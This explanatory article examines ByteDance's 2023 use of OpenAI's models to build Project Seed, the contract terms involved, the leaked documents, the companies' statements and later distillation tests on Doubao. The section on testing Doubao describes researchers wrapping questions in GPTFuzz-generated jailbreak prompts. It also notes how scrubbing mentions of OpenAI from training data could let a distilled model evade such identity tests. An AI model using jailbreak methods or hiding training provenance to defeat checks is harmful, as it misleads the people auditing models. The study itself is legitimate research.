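# ByteDance's use of OpenAI's API to build its models and the 2023 account suspension

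## Project Seed, OpenAI's API and the ban on building competing models

In 2023 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a prompt. It used models from an American rival, OpenAI, in the process. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT, set the standard for LLMs that year. Businesses could pay to use them, but OpenAI's terms prohibited using their output to build competing models. In December 2023 the technology news site The Verge reported from internal documents that ByteDance had done so, and OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account the same day. ByteDance replied that it had used GPT-generated data early in the project and had since removed it.

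Whether ByteDance broke the rules depends on what it did with the outputs and whose rules it had agreed to, since there were two sets.

### ByteDance's late start

ByteDance grew rich on its short-video apps, TikTok abroad and Douyin in China, which use AI to predict what a viewer will want to watch next. Few companies were better at this, but language models caught ByteDance off guard. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In early 2024 ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, complained that staff had started talking about ChatGPT only in 2023 and were "not sensitive enough to external changes", according to Lim (2024), in *ByteDance CEO is mad at his employees for missing the AI wave*.

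ByteDance started Project Seed, its code name for the effort to build a foundation language model, about a year before the story broke, near the end of 2022. That date and most of what outsiders know about the early project come from Alex Heath's 2023 Verge article, *ByteDance is secretly using OpenAI’s tech to build a competitor*, which made the affair public. Zhu Wenjia, ByteDance's head of search, led the project, and Zhang Yiming, the co-founder and former chief executive, followed it closely. Staff had to sign separate nondisclosure agreements to work on it. Most of them were in China, with some in the United States, and they developed the model on servers in China.

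By December 2023 the Seed model had around 200 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Heath compares this with 175 billion for GPT-3.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI bans TikTok company Bytedance from ChatGPT due to possible data theft* gives that figure for the older GPT-3 and adds that size had become a weaker guide to quality. ByteDance had ordered the team to match GPT-3.5 by the end of 2023 and GPT-4 by the middle of 2024. The first product was Doubao, a consumer chatbot that ByteDance launched in China in August 2023. ByteDance was still developing a platform for business chatbots, which it planned to sell through its cloud division.

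### Two ways to buy OpenAI's models

OpenAI sells access to its models through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send prompts to a model and receive text in return. The model's parameters stay on the provider's computers. Because software can send prompts continuously without anyone typing them, a customer with enough money can collect a large amount of text.

In 2023 a company could buy this access from OpenAI or Microsoft. If it bought from OpenAI, it accepted OpenAI's business terms, and OpenAI ran the service and had the record of use. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service sells access to the same models under Microsoft's contract. Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw told Heath that customers had to apply and were approved one by one. Heath reports that ByteDance was buying its access through Microsoft. ByteDance evidently also had an OpenAI account, since OpenAI suspended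 one.

Microsoft and OpenAI have separate usage records as well as separate contracts. Stand Together's *Azure OpenAI*, a nonprofit's information page, repeats Microsoft's assurance that customers' prompts and outputs are not available to OpenAI and that the Azure service does not interact with the services OpenAI runs. *Azure OpenAI data restrictions*, a moderator's answer on a Microsoft forum (YutongTie-MSFT, 2023), explained that Azure stored and processed data partly to monitor for abuse. So if a customer sent a million prompts through Azure and a hundred through its OpenAI account, OpenAI's own logs would show only the hundred. Any statement by OpenAI about how much a customer used "our API" may therefore leave out use through Azure.

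### What one model can take from another

A hypothetical company, Lantern, is building a general chatbot. It has collected 10,000 questions with answers from the web, including one about why rice comes out wet, and has paid for API access to a larger company's model. It could use that access in three ways.

Lantern could use the larger model to label data. It sends each question with its web answer and asks for a rating from 1 to 5. The rice answer gets a 2, so Lantern drops it. People still wrote all the remaining text. The larger model adds only one digit per example, but 10,000 ratings together carry information about what counts as helpful, rude or too long.

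Lantern could instead discard the web answers, send the larger model only the 10,000 questions, and train its own model on the replies. Training adjusts the new model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to each successive word of each reply. This passes on far more than a rating does, including facts, phrasing, the structure of explanations and the habit of declining certain requests. It also passes on mistakes, so if the larger model gives wrong advice about rinsing rice, Lantern's model will probably learn to give it too. Writing about ByteDance's case, The Decoder says that such data can help a competitor get to a better model much faster, but can also spread one model's errors and biases to another.

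Lantern could instead wait until its model is finished and use the larger model to score it. Both models answer 500 new questions, the larger model picks the better reply in each pair, and Lantern's model wins 190 times. None of the API's output has affected the parameters of Lantern's model. Lantern has a score and a list of 310 losses, which its engineers may or may not act on.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which in this dispute belongs to a different company. Training on answers supplied by the larger model is distillation in the strict sense. Researchers also use the word for training a new model to match the old one's probabilities for every possible next word, but a customer who receives only finished text can't do this. Labelling is a borderline case. If Lantern trains its chatbot to reproduce the larger model's ratings, it is training on outputs,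 though they contain very little information. If it only uses the ratings to sort web pages, that is hardly distillation. Using the larger model to score a finished model is evaluation, not distillation.

ByteDance's spokesperson described what the company had done as "annotation", the industry term for labelling. Annotators attach labels and ratings to data, but they also write example answers for a system to imitate. A company that admits to using GPT "for annotation" may therefore have used it to produce 10,000 one-digit ratings or 10,000 essays.

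### The wording in 2023

OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), in the version of 14 November, were in force when the story broke. Clause 2(e), the competing-model clause, forbade customers to use outputs "to develop any artificial intelligence models that compete with our products and services". Two exceptions followed:

- Customers could use outputs to develop models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", such as classifiers, which sort items into categories, and embeddings, which turn text into numbers so that software can compare it. The condition was that these models were "not distributed or made commercially available to third parties".
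- They could also use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's own models, that is, to train a model that OpenAI already offered a little further for their own purposes.

OpenAI's terms did not always include these exceptions. In its terms of 14 March 2023, when Project Seed was a few months old, OpenAI (2023) barred customers from using output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI" and made no exception for classifiers. By 28 August, the date of an earlier edition of OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), both exceptions were in place. ByteDance says it used GPT for annotation early in the project and removed the data around the middle of 2023, so much of that work may have come before the exception that would help it most.

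In the November contract, OpenAI assigned any rights it had in the output to the customer, so the customer owned the text but still could not use it to train a competing model. The restriction is a promise the customer makes in return for access, and it does not depend on OpenAI owning the text. This does not settle whether such promises would hold up in court.

Microsoft's equivalent ban was broader. In its Product Terms of 16 January 2024, a month after the story, Microsoft (2024) forbade customers to use its generative AI services or their outputs to "create, train, or improve (directly or indirectly)" any "similar or competing product or service". It allowed some fine-tuning of models for the customer's use inside Azure, as far as its registration form permitted, but made no exception for classifiers. The terms in force at the suspension may have differed in detail, but Heath wrote in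 December that Microsoft had the same policy as OpenAI.

### Applying it to labels, answers and scores

Both contracts plainly cover training on GPT's answers, so almost the only defence left is that the new model does not compete. ByteDance said that it offered Doubao only in China and used GPT in products for other markets, so it could argue that the two did not serve the same customers. This argument is weak under OpenAI's clause, which has no geographical limit, because the project explicitly aimed to match GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and one of its planned products was a bot platform for businesses. It is weaker still under Microsoft's clause, which bans "similar" products whether or not they share a market.

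Whether annotation is allowed depends on the contract and on what the labels were for. If Lantern uses its ratings to train a small filter that sorts web pages, and keeps the filter to itself, OpenAI's November exception seems to allow it. It is less clear whether Lantern may then use the filter to pick training data for a chatbot it sells, because the exception permits the filter as a classifier but doesn't specify what the classifier may help to make. One reading is that this use is allowed, since it would be strange to permit a filter nobody may use for anything. Another is that Lantern has still used outputs to develop a competing model, with an extra stage in the middle. If the ratings or answers go straight into the chatbot's training data, the exception doesn't apply, because a chatbot is not a classifier and Lantern distributes it to the public.

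Microsoft's customers did not have this leeway. Labels that make a chatbot better improve it at least indirectly, and the January 2024 wording has no exception for classifiers. ByteDance bought its access from Microsoft, so the stricter wording probably applies to most of what it did.

Whether evaluating a model against GPT breaks the ban is open to argument. Testing is a normal part of developing a model, and a team that studies its 310 losses and retrains has used the outputs to develop something. But a score alone doesn't change the model, and a company can make much the same comparison between two chatbots before buying one. The answer seems to depend on what the team does with the score. Project Seed had orders to catch GPT-3.5, so it needed to know how far behind it was in order to close the gap. (Published benchmark results could have given a rough idea without any API.) On that reading,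 Seed's regular evaluation against GPT was part of development, and Heath counts it among the violations. Microsoft's wording, "improve" with "indirectly" attached, makes this case easier to argue than OpenAI's "develop".

A later change by Microsoft may support the other side. In May 2026, according to its *Summary of Changes* (2026), Microsoft added a rule to the terms for its Office programs against using bot-generated outputs to "develop, train, evaluate, improve" AI models. Since the new rule lists evaluation separately, perhaps the older clauses didn't cover it. But Microsoft described the addition as clarifying what it had intended all along, and the rule concerns Office, so this is weak evidence at most.

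### OpenAI's clause today

OpenAI replaced its business terms with a new Services Agreement on 31 May 2025, according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement* (2025), a post on its developer forum. Clause 3.3(e) of the version dated 1 May 2025 bars customers, "except for a Permitted Exception", from using outputs to "develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". The exceptions, now listed in the definitions at the back, are the same two as in 2023, with the fine-tuning one broadened slightly to include customizing models through other OpenAI services. A revised agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, and ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, found that edition still live in October 2026.

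The ban changed little between 2023 and 2025, and it still does not mention evaluation by name. OpenAI changed the surrounding rules more. The 2025 agreement also forbids customers from bypassing rate limits, which cap how many prompts they may send in a given time and so make it harder to harvest answers in bulk. After a suspension, OpenAI may share information about the offending prompts and outputs where that is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other parties.

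Since 2025 OpenAI has also been able to suspend a customer for violating the agreement itself. Under the November 2023 terms, it could suspend access only where the law required it, to prevent a security risk or a credible risk of harm or liability, or for repeated or material violations of its "OpenAI Policies". Those policies were separate from the main contract, which contained the competing-model clause. To cut off a customer for breaking that clause alone, OpenAI would have had to argue that the breach created a risk of harm to OpenAI, or else give written notice and allow thirty days for the customer to fix the breach before terminating the contract.

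## The leaked documents and the companies' statements of December 2023

Alex Heath published his report on 15 December 2023 in Command Line, his newsletter for The Verge. He had seen internal ByteDance documents, read staff conversations and heard from at least one person with firsthand knowledge of the company. He published only a few quoted phrases from this material, and nobody else has published the rest since. Readers can't check his account against the originals, so it matters whether each claim rests on documents or on what someone told him.

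### What Heath saw and what people told him

In *ByteDance is secretly using OpenAI's tech to build a competitor*, Heath reports, based on the documents, that ByteDance relied on OpenAI's API during "nearly every phase of development" of its foundation model, including training and evaluation. Heath also reports that a few months before December, ByteDance told staff to stop using GPT-generated text in "any stage of model development". This was around the time it won Chinese regulatory approval to release the model through Doubao. The order is good evidence that the practice existed, because companies don't usually tell staff to stop doing something they aren't doing. It also counts somewhat in ByteDance's favour, since the company tried to end the practice before any journalist wrote about it.

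The chats are harder to interpret. Heath read conversations on Lark, ByteDance's internal messaging service, about how to "whitewash" the evidence through "data desensitization". Desensitizing data means removing or masking identifying traces in it. AI Business' *TikTok Parent Allegedly Used OpenAI’s API to Build Rival Models* points out that companies normally do this to protect personal or commercially sensitive information. The term could cover stripping phone numbers from a question before sending it to GPT, or deleting every mention of OpenAI from GPT's replies before training a model on them. An engineer might delete those mentions only to keep the new chatbot from introducing itself as ChatGPT, but doing so would also make it harder to detect that GPT's replies were in the training data.

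"Whitewash" suggests that ByteDance's staff were talking about concealment, but Heath quoted only that word, which may be a translation from Chinese. He reported only that staff discussed the idea. AI Business went further in its retelling, writing that developers allegedly disguised their use of the API.

Relying on what people told him, Heath wrote that in December ByteDance was still using the API in ways that broke both OpenAI's and Microsoft's terms, including to evaluate the model behind Doubao. Two days later, ByteDance confirmed that it still used GPT for evaluation. Heath's anonymous source inside the affair said that the company claimed to want everything to be legal, "but they really just don't want to get caught". That is one person's view of other people's motives, and outsiders can't check it.

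Heath also wrote that Project Seed staff regularly hit their maximum allowance for API access. He gave no source for this, and it may have come from the documents or from a conversation. His report gives no other indication of how much the staff used the API.

### The suspension

At 6:40 p.m. Eastern time on the day of publication, Heath added a statement from OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix. Felix said that ByteDance's use of the API had been "minimal", but that OpenAI had suspended ByteDance's account "while we further investigate". If OpenAI found that the usage broke its policies, Felix said, it would either ask ByteDance to make the necessary changes or terminate the account.

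OpenAI had therefore not concluded that ByteDance broke the rules. It still hadn't done so publicly on 19 December, when it sent the same statement to CNN. It could count ByteDance's prompts within hours, but a log of prompts and replies doesn't show what a customer later did with the replies. (Heath had heard that OpenAI was working on a way to identify its API's output, which suggests that it couldn't yet do this reliably.)

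Felix referred to "usage policies" and did not mention the competing-model clause. His wording also fits the contract, which listed violations of OpenAI's policies as grounds for suspension but not a breach of that clause alone. A lawyer may have chosen the phrase, or it may have been standard wording for a spokesperson.

Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, described the approval process for Azure customers and said that Microsoft had processes to detect misuse and cut off companies that violated its code of conduct, but he did not say whether ByteDance had violated it. Heath then asked whether Microsoft would suspend ByteDance too. The Verge's *OpenAI suspends ByteDance's account after it used GPT*, his short follow-up that day, includes the question but no answer. Most of ByteDance's GPT use had gone through Azure, according to the same follow-up, so Microsoft probably had the most useful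 records, but it disclosed nothing from them.

### ByteDance's replies

ByteDance gave its account in stages, and the details changed between them.

On 15 December, ByteDance spokesperson Jodi Seth responded to a detailed list of facts from Heath. He paraphrased her as saying that ByteDance had used GPT-generated data to annotate the model early in Project Seed's development, and had removed that data from its training set around mid-2023. He quoted her directly as saying that ByteDance had a licence from Microsoft to use the GPT APIs, and that it used GPT in products outside China but its own model for Doubao.

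This was ByteDance's most damaging statement in the affair, because data can be removed from a training set only if it was included in the first place. Heath paraphrased Seth's admission rather than quoting it, which leaves some room for error, but ByteDance's later statements did not retract it.

**17 December.** Two days later, a Sunday, ByteDance issued a longer statement. Machine Heart, a Chinese technology outlet, published it as four points:

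1. At the beginning of 2023, when the technical team was just starting to explore large models, some engineers used GPT's API in research on a smaller, experimental model. ByteDance only tested this model, did not plan to launch it and never used it externally. The practice stopped after the company introduced checks on GPT API calls in April.
2. Also in April, the model team prohibited adding GPT-generated data to the training sets of ByteDance's models, and trained engineers to follow the terms of service.
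3. In September the company carried out another round of internal checks. One measure was to sample training data in batches and test its similarity to GPT's output, to prevent data annotators from using GPT privately.
4. In the following days ByteDance would conduct another comprehensive review.

ByteDance also told Machine Heart that it was in contact with OpenAI to clear up misunderstandings caused by outside reports. It said in the South China Morning Post's *TikTok owner ByteDance says use of OpenAI technology in compliance* that its engineers still used OpenAI's API, alongside other companies' models, "to a very limited extent" for evaluation and testing, "such as score benchmarking". Benchmarking here means comparing models' scores on the same tests.

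On 19 December, CNN's *TikTok parent ByteDance says it's using OpenAI technology*, by Laura He, reported a third reply from the company. A spokesperson repeated that engineers used GPT to a very limited extent in evaluation, that Microsoft had licensed the access, and that ByteDance had announced in April that GPT data should stay out of its training sets. The article does not mention the experimental model or the mid-year removal of data.

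News outlets presented much the same material in opposite ways. Caixin's *ByteDance Rebuts Claims It Violated OpenAI Terms of Use* (2023) treated it as a denial, while CNN called it an "admission". Both descriptions are fair, because ByteDance, in denying that it had broken the terms, confirmed that it had used GPT in the early research and was still using it for testing.

### The April ban and the September check

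ByteDance did not explain how it tested for similarity. Lantern, the hypothetical chatbot company, might pay annotators to write answers to 10,000 questions and suspect that some annotators are pasting in GPT's replies. It could run a simple test by picking 200 answers at random, sending the same questions to GPT and measuring how much wording each pair of answers shares. If an annotator's advice on wet rice matches GPT's almost sentence for sentence, the annotator probably copied it.

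The method can catch annotators who paste in GPT's replies, but it may miss some because GPT can word its answer differently each time. Annotators who rewrite the reply will often go undetected. If Lantern lowers the threshold to catch more of them, it will also wrongly flag honest annotators, because there are only a few ways to word a simple instruction like rinsing rice. ByteDance published neither the sample size nor the result, so outsiders can't tell how much GPT text the September check found, if any.

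The check shows that, five months after the ban, ByteDance thought GPT text might still be getting into its data. That could be ordinary caution, because annotators work through many questions and have an incentive to let a chatbot do the writing, whatever the policy is.

There is little independent evidence for either control. In August 2026 Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* summarized a report by the Chinese outlet Guixinren, which relied on anonymous people familiar with ByteDance's deliberations. The report's account of 2023 includes the small research model, the April checks, the ban on GPT data and the later similarity test. It follows ByteDance's statement so closely that it may derive from it. In this account, however, ByteDance compared its models' outputs with GPT's, whereas the company had said that it compared its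 training data. Testing the outputs would show whether a finished model had come to sound like GPT, whatever the cause. The report may describe a second test that ByteDance never mentioned, but an error in the retelling seems more likely.

### Where the accounts differ

| | Heath | ByteDance, 15 December | ByteDance, 17 and 19 December | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Training and evaluation, in nearly every phase | Annotation, early on | Early research; benchmarking since | No finding |
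| Model | Project Seed's foundation model | Project Seed | A small experimental model, never launched | Not addressed |
| End of use | Order to stop a few months before December; evaluation continued | Data removed around mid-2023 | Research use stopped in April; benchmarking continued | Not addressed |
| Amount | Staff regularly hit their limits | Not addressed | "Very limited" for evaluation | "Minimal" on its own API |

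The dates given for when ByteDance stopped using GPT data are compatible if it stopped in stages. It could have banned new GPT data in April, left the old data in its training sets until the middle of the year, and then extended the ban to every stage of development as Doubao approached its release. ByteDance would still have exaggerated when it told AI Business that the practice had "stopped immediately" in April, because the clean-up would have lasted into the summer.

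Another possibility is that staff ignored the April ban and ByteDance had to repeat it. The later order and the September check both fit this explanation. The Chinese commentator 胡说成理 (2026) takes a similar view in *反蒸馏* ("Anti-distillation"), accepting that the April rule existed but concluding that it failed to prevent what Heath later reported. Heath quoted only five words of the later order. The full text might settle the matter, since it would probably show whether ByteDance was widening the rule or enforcing it.

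The phrase "any stage of model development" seems to cover evaluation, which ByteDance says it continued. Perhaps managers thought the order applied only to text used to train models, not to test scores.

Removing the GPT-generated data would also not have undone its effects, because deleting training data does not change the parameters of a model already trained on it. ByteDance would have had to retrain the model without that data, starting from a version that predated its use. ByteDance did not say whether it had done this, and no other December statement addressed it, although it matters more than the exact date of the ban. Doubao came out in August, a month or two after the reported removal, so its first model may have been trained on the cleaned data or developed from an earlier model.

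ByteDance's statements differed on which model GPT helped to build. On 15 December its spokesperson referred to Project Seed, but by 17 December the company was referring to a small experimental model that never left the company. Both accounts could be true. Project Seed was only about a month old at the beginning of 2023, and developers commonly test ideas on small models before paying to train a large one, so a small test model may have been most of what the project had at that stage.

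ByteDance removed GPT's output from its training data in the middle of the year. If that output had only gone into a test model that engineers stopped working on in April, there should have been little left to remove. Leftover files may have sat unused in a shared collection until someone cleared them out, but a simpler explanation is that the data had spread beyond the experiment. The company's first statement also deserves more weight because it was an admission against its own interest. ByteDance had more time to prepare the second, and by then OpenAI had suspended its account.

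The distinction bears on whether ByteDance breached OpenAI's competing-model clause. ByteDance could argue that a model it never meant to release didn't compete with anyone, but it can't easily argue this about Project Seed. Even for a test model the argument is incomplete, because a team can use what it learns from a small model to build a large one without copying any GPT replies.

OpenAI called ByteDance's use minimal even though staff regularly ran out of allowance, probably in large part because ByteDance also used OpenAI's models through Azure. 胡说成理 describes the two claims as contradictory, but Felix was describing use of OpenAI's own API. If most of ByteDance's prompts went through Azure, as The Verge reported, they would not have appeared in OpenAI's logs. TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, mentioned the Azure route and OpenAI's "minimal" in the same sentence but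 did not say that one might explain the other.

The statement that staff "regularly hit their max allowance" does not show how heavily they used the API, because Heath did not report the size of the allowance. If Lantern's allowance were 60 prompts a minute, an engineer running a script over 10,000 questions would be at the limit for nearly three hours, but 10,000 prompts is a tiny volume for a provider with millions of users. If the allowance were 6,000 a minute and staff used all of it every day, they could collect more than eight million replies daily.

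ByteDance's use of Azure doesn't explain its own phrase, "to a very limited extent", in the same way, because ByteDance knew about its use through both OpenAI and Microsoft. But it applied the phrase to evaluation at the end of 2023, and Heath described the use of OpenAI's technology as more brazen early in the project. ByteDance gave no figure for those early months. Even a large total from Microsoft would have needed to be broken down by purpose, because it would also have included activity by users of ByteDance's GPT-based products outside China.

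### What the unpublished documents can prove

The documents are very probably genuine. ByteDance had the strongest reason to call them fake and was in the best position to know, yet it complained only of misunderstandings. It also confirmed the main points Heath took from them: GPT data had been used in Project Seed's early development, and the company had told staff to stop using it. ByteDance did not mention the Lark chats in its replies to the press. That silence proves little, but the company had three opportunities to give an innocent explanation for "data desensitization" if it had one.

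Later coverage adds almost no support for the claims that ByteDance did not confirm. The South China Morning Post, Caixin, CNN, AI Business, TechNode and Machine Heart all obtained or repeated statements from the companies, but they relied on Heath for their accounts of the documents. The claim that ByteDance used the API in nearly every phase therefore has only one source.

Even if accurate, Heath's phrase "nearly every phase" doesn't specify how much ByteDance used GPT at each stage. It would fit a team that had GPT rate a few thousand examples, write a few hundred answers and score the finished model, as well as one that trained its chatbot mainly on GPT's replies. ByteDance's own word, "annotation", is just as vague.

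The documents, as Heath described them, also don't show whether anyone carried out the plan discussed on Lark, or whether the model that ByteDance released as Doubao in August was trained on text generated by GPT. Answering those questions would require that model's training data, which ByteDance has, and the Azure records of what Project Seed's staff requested, which Microsoft has unless it has deleted them.

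## Payments, model tests and insiders' accounts since 2024

OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account in December 2023, but in March 2024 TikTok was paying Microsoft nearly $20 million a month for OpenAI's models. The Information published the figure in 2024, citing one person who had seen internal financial documents. TikTok's payments made up close to a quarter of the about $83 million a month that Microsoft was then making from reselling these models.

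ByteDance therefore still had access to GPT through Azure after the suspension, which closed only its account with OpenAI, probably the less important of the two. Microsoft had told Heath that it could cut off customers who misused its service. It may have found no misuse, or it may have been reluctant to investigate a customer worth some $240 million a year. The size of the Azure bill also makes it easier to believe OpenAI's description of ByteDance's use of OpenAI's own API as "minimal", although spending through Azure may have grown a lot between December and March.

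The bill of $20 million a month does not show what TikTok wanted the models for. ByteDance had said that it used GPT in products outside China, and TikTok is the largest of these, so all the money could have gone on ordinary features for users. It could also have paid for a lot of training data, which is cheap. 胡说成理 recalls that in 2023 Stanford researchers trained a chatbot, Alpaca, on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, and that people celebrated it for costing only a few hundred dollars. At that rate, half a million examples would cost a few thousand dollars, too little to stand out in TikTok's monthly bill.

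The payments also came after the months in dispute, since ByteDance says it had removed GPT's output from its training data by mid-2023. DCD, a data centre trade publication, noted that TikTok's spending after March 2024 was unknown.

### An investigation without a published result

OpenAI had said it was suspending the account while it investigated further. By August 2026 it had published no conclusion, according to 胡说成理, and no result has surfaced since. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI finished the investigation, whether it found against ByteDance, or whether it restored the account or closed it for good.

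Meanwhile, American AI companies made it harder for Chinese companies to become customers. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers that from 9 July it would block API traffic from countries where it did not offer services, including China. The block applied to OpenAI's own API and depended on where the traffic came from, so it did not automatically affect Azure customers or ByteDance's offices abroad.

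In September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, went further and barred companies more than half owned by firms headquartered in unsupported countries such as China, wherever those companies operated. A ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore would fall under this rule and could not use Claude for anything, so the question of whether annotation or evaluation breaks a competing-model clause would hardly arise.

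### Testing Doubao for traces of GPT

A model trained on GPT's answers may sound like GPT or even identify itself as ChatGPT. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for both signs in ByteDance's Doubao-Pro-32k and in models from other companies.

In the first test, the researchers asked each model who had developed it, where its team was based and similar questions. They wrapped the questions in jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's training, and a program called GPTFuzz kept the prompts that worked and produced variations on them. A claim by Doubao that OpenAI had built it would have counted as a sign of distillation. Doubao and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave almost no suspicious answers. DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and GLM-4-Plus, from the Chinese company Zhipu, gave the most.

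For the second test, the researchers put the same questions to each model and to GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024. Another LLM then rated each pair of answers from 1 to 5 for similarity in style, logic and content. The researchers also measured how much the answers' two-word sequences overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Company | Rated similarity to GPT-4o | Shared word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
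| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 3.628 | 0.213 |
| Doubao-Pro-32k | ByteDance | 3.720 | 0.216 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 3.740 | 0.189 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 3.880 | 0.164 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 4.045 | 0.277 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 4.102 | 0.220 |
| Qwen-Max | Alibaba | 4.174 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o, earlier version | OpenAI | 4.240 | 0.269 |

Doubao had the second-lowest rating of the eleven models the researchers compared with GPT-4o. They concluded that most well-known models showed a high degree of distillation, with Claude, Doubao and Gemini as exceptions.

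This result slightly favors ByteDance, but it is less solid than the ranking suggests. Doubao's score for shared word pairs (0.216) is almost the same as that of DeepSeek-V3 (0.220), one of the models the researchers suspected. On mathematics problems alone, Doubao's rating was 4.125 and DeepSeek's was 4.130, though correct solutions tend to look alike.

To check that the rating responds to distillation, Lee and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on their own evaluation data. On one set of questions, its rating rose from 3.554 after one pass through the data to 4.222 after three. This shows that the rating detects imitation when a model has trained on the test questions. A company that distilled GPT would have used other questions, so the effect might be much weaker.

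A worse problem with the identity test is that developers may be able to pass it by curating a model's training data. Lee and colleagues describe Microsoft's Phi-4 as explicitly designed for GPT distillation, yet it didn't get the highest score. Most of its answers named Microsoft, or Microsoft together with OpenAI, as its developer, and the researchers concluded that Microsoft had deliberately curated the data about the model's identity. ByteDance's staff discussed "data desensitization" on Lark in 2023. If that meant deleting mentions of OpenAI from GPT's replies, a model trained on the cleaned replies could also pass.

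Training a base model to behave as an assistant ordinarily has a similar effect. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, which had learned from a large body of text but had not yet had this training, scored 0.208 for claiming to be another company's model, where 1 would mean that every attempt to elicit such a claim succeeded. The finished version scored 0.001. Lee and colleagues tested Doubao only as a finished product.

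A model can also fail the test even if nobody used distillation to build it. People have posted ChatGPT's answers all over the web since late 2022, so companies that collect web pages for training pick up those answers too. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.288 on the same measure, higher than any Qwen model in that comparison. In May 2026, 胡说成理 reports, developers asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in Chinese what model it was, and it answered that it was Qwen. Most specialists blamed AI-written text on the Chinese web. Doubao could therefore have some of GPT's traits even if ByteDance had followed all its own rules.

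None of this covers 2023. Lee and colleagues published in January 2025 and compared Doubao with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. By then ByteDance had had well over a year to replace the model it launched in August 2023, and a company can train a new model on new data whenever it can pay for the computing. If a 2025 model showed no sign of training on GPT's answers, that could mean that the first model wasn't trained on them either, or that ByteDance had stopped using them in between. A test of the first Doubao would be stronger evidence, if ByteDance still has a copy.

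In August 2025, Seed, the group that now builds ByteDance's models, released Seed-OSS, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it. This gave outsiders better material for testing the company's later practice. Seed published two base versions, one trained partly on synthetic (model-generated) instruction data and one trained without it. ByteDance explained that such data might affect later research. 胡说成理 takes this as a sign of caution about training on model output, which seems fair, but the release does not show whose model generated the data.

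### Three arguments inside Seed

In late July 2026 Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's co-founder, told Seed's staff that they would not distil other companies' models to catch up. Several outlets have their own sources for this, so there is little reason to doubt that he said it. The Information heard it from two employees, according to *消息称张一鸣反对通过蒸馏手段来提升字节 AI 模型能力* (杨, 2026). Reuters reported that the state-backed outlet The Paper cited people within the company and quoted Zhang as opposing the use of "others' output to achieve short-term leaderboard rankings". *张一鸣：字节seed不会依赖AI蒸馏技术改进模型* (罗, 2026), a Beijing News article, relied on a ByteDance insider.

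The events leading up to the meeting are less certain because the detailed account comes from one journalist, Luo Yihang of Guixinren, who drew on anonymous people familiar with the deliberations. According to Pekingnology's English version, Seed had at least three major debates about distillation.

The first came after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025. Some researchers wanted to improve reasoning quickly by adding answers from the best closed American models to Seed's training data, while keeping the rest of Seed's training process. ByteDance rejected the proposal.

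The idea came back around the end of 2025 with more support. American laboratories were installing Nvidia's new Blackwell chips, which US export rules kept from Chinese companies. Supporters argued that better data could make up for weaker chips. They said Seed could learn from the results of another company that had already used computing power to find out which approaches worked, and save its own computing power for something else. Top management again did not approve the idea.

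In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that outperformed Seed's although Moonshot had less money and fewer chips. Researchers then proposed distilling only open-weight models as a compromise. ByteDance could run these on its own servers, without creating accounts or getting around regional blocks, and many of their licences allowed more than OpenAI's terms did. Zhang rejected this as well. After the meeting Seed explicitly banned the distillation of open-weight models, including K3, but researchers may still train one ByteDance model on the outputs of another.

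胡说成理 notes that outsiders cannot cross-check the three debates, but two other accounts support the general picture. Employees told The Information that the argument was old and flared up whenever a strong Chinese open-weight model appeared. In December 2026, a Seed executive publicly confirmed that the team had discussed distillation and decided against it.

If Luo's account is right, it is the best evidence that ByteDance had given up its early practice, because researchers who were already training on GPT's answers would not have needed to ask for permission in January 2025. Managers apparently thought some developers might still privately feed other models' outputs into training, however. 吕 (2026), in *张一鸣定调坚持自研后，字节开了一场全员会*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that Seed had introduced checks for unusual API activity and stronger data filters to prevent this.

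Seed's poor results are also consistent with the policy of not distilling. *赌注十万亿* ("A ten-trillion bet"), an article for the technology site Leiphone (高, 2026), reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Seed 2.1 Pro 21st and Kimi K3 second in August 2026. Employees told The Information that people saw the refusal to distil as one reason Seed lagged. But weaker chips would produce the same gap, and a laboratory can distil and still do badly.

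### TikTok or long-term research

The Information, citing people close to ByteDance, reported that one reason for the ban was the company's difficult history with the US government over TikTok. But Luo's sources gave TikTok's future "almost zero" weight as a reason. 吕 reported that Liang Rubo, the chief executive, also told a staff meeting on 6 August that it was guesswork to say outside pressure was behind the policy. Liang said the company wanted its team to delay gratification and build a sound technical base.

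胡说成理 thinks the ban on open-weight models counts against the TikTok explanation. Distilling K3 would have required no fake accounts and broken no American company's terms, so a company worried only about Washington could have allowed it. This is a good argument, but K3 was an awkward example because, days before the meeting, a White House official had accused Moonshot of building it with outputs from Anthropic's Claude. If ByteDance had then trained on K3, American officials could have accused it of using Claude indirectly.

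The two explanations could both be true. The Information described TikTok as one reason, and Zhang could have believed in independent research while knowing that it also kept ByteDance out of trouble. Liang's denial carries less weight because a chief executive would be unlikely to tell all his staff that fear of Washington had set the research policy.

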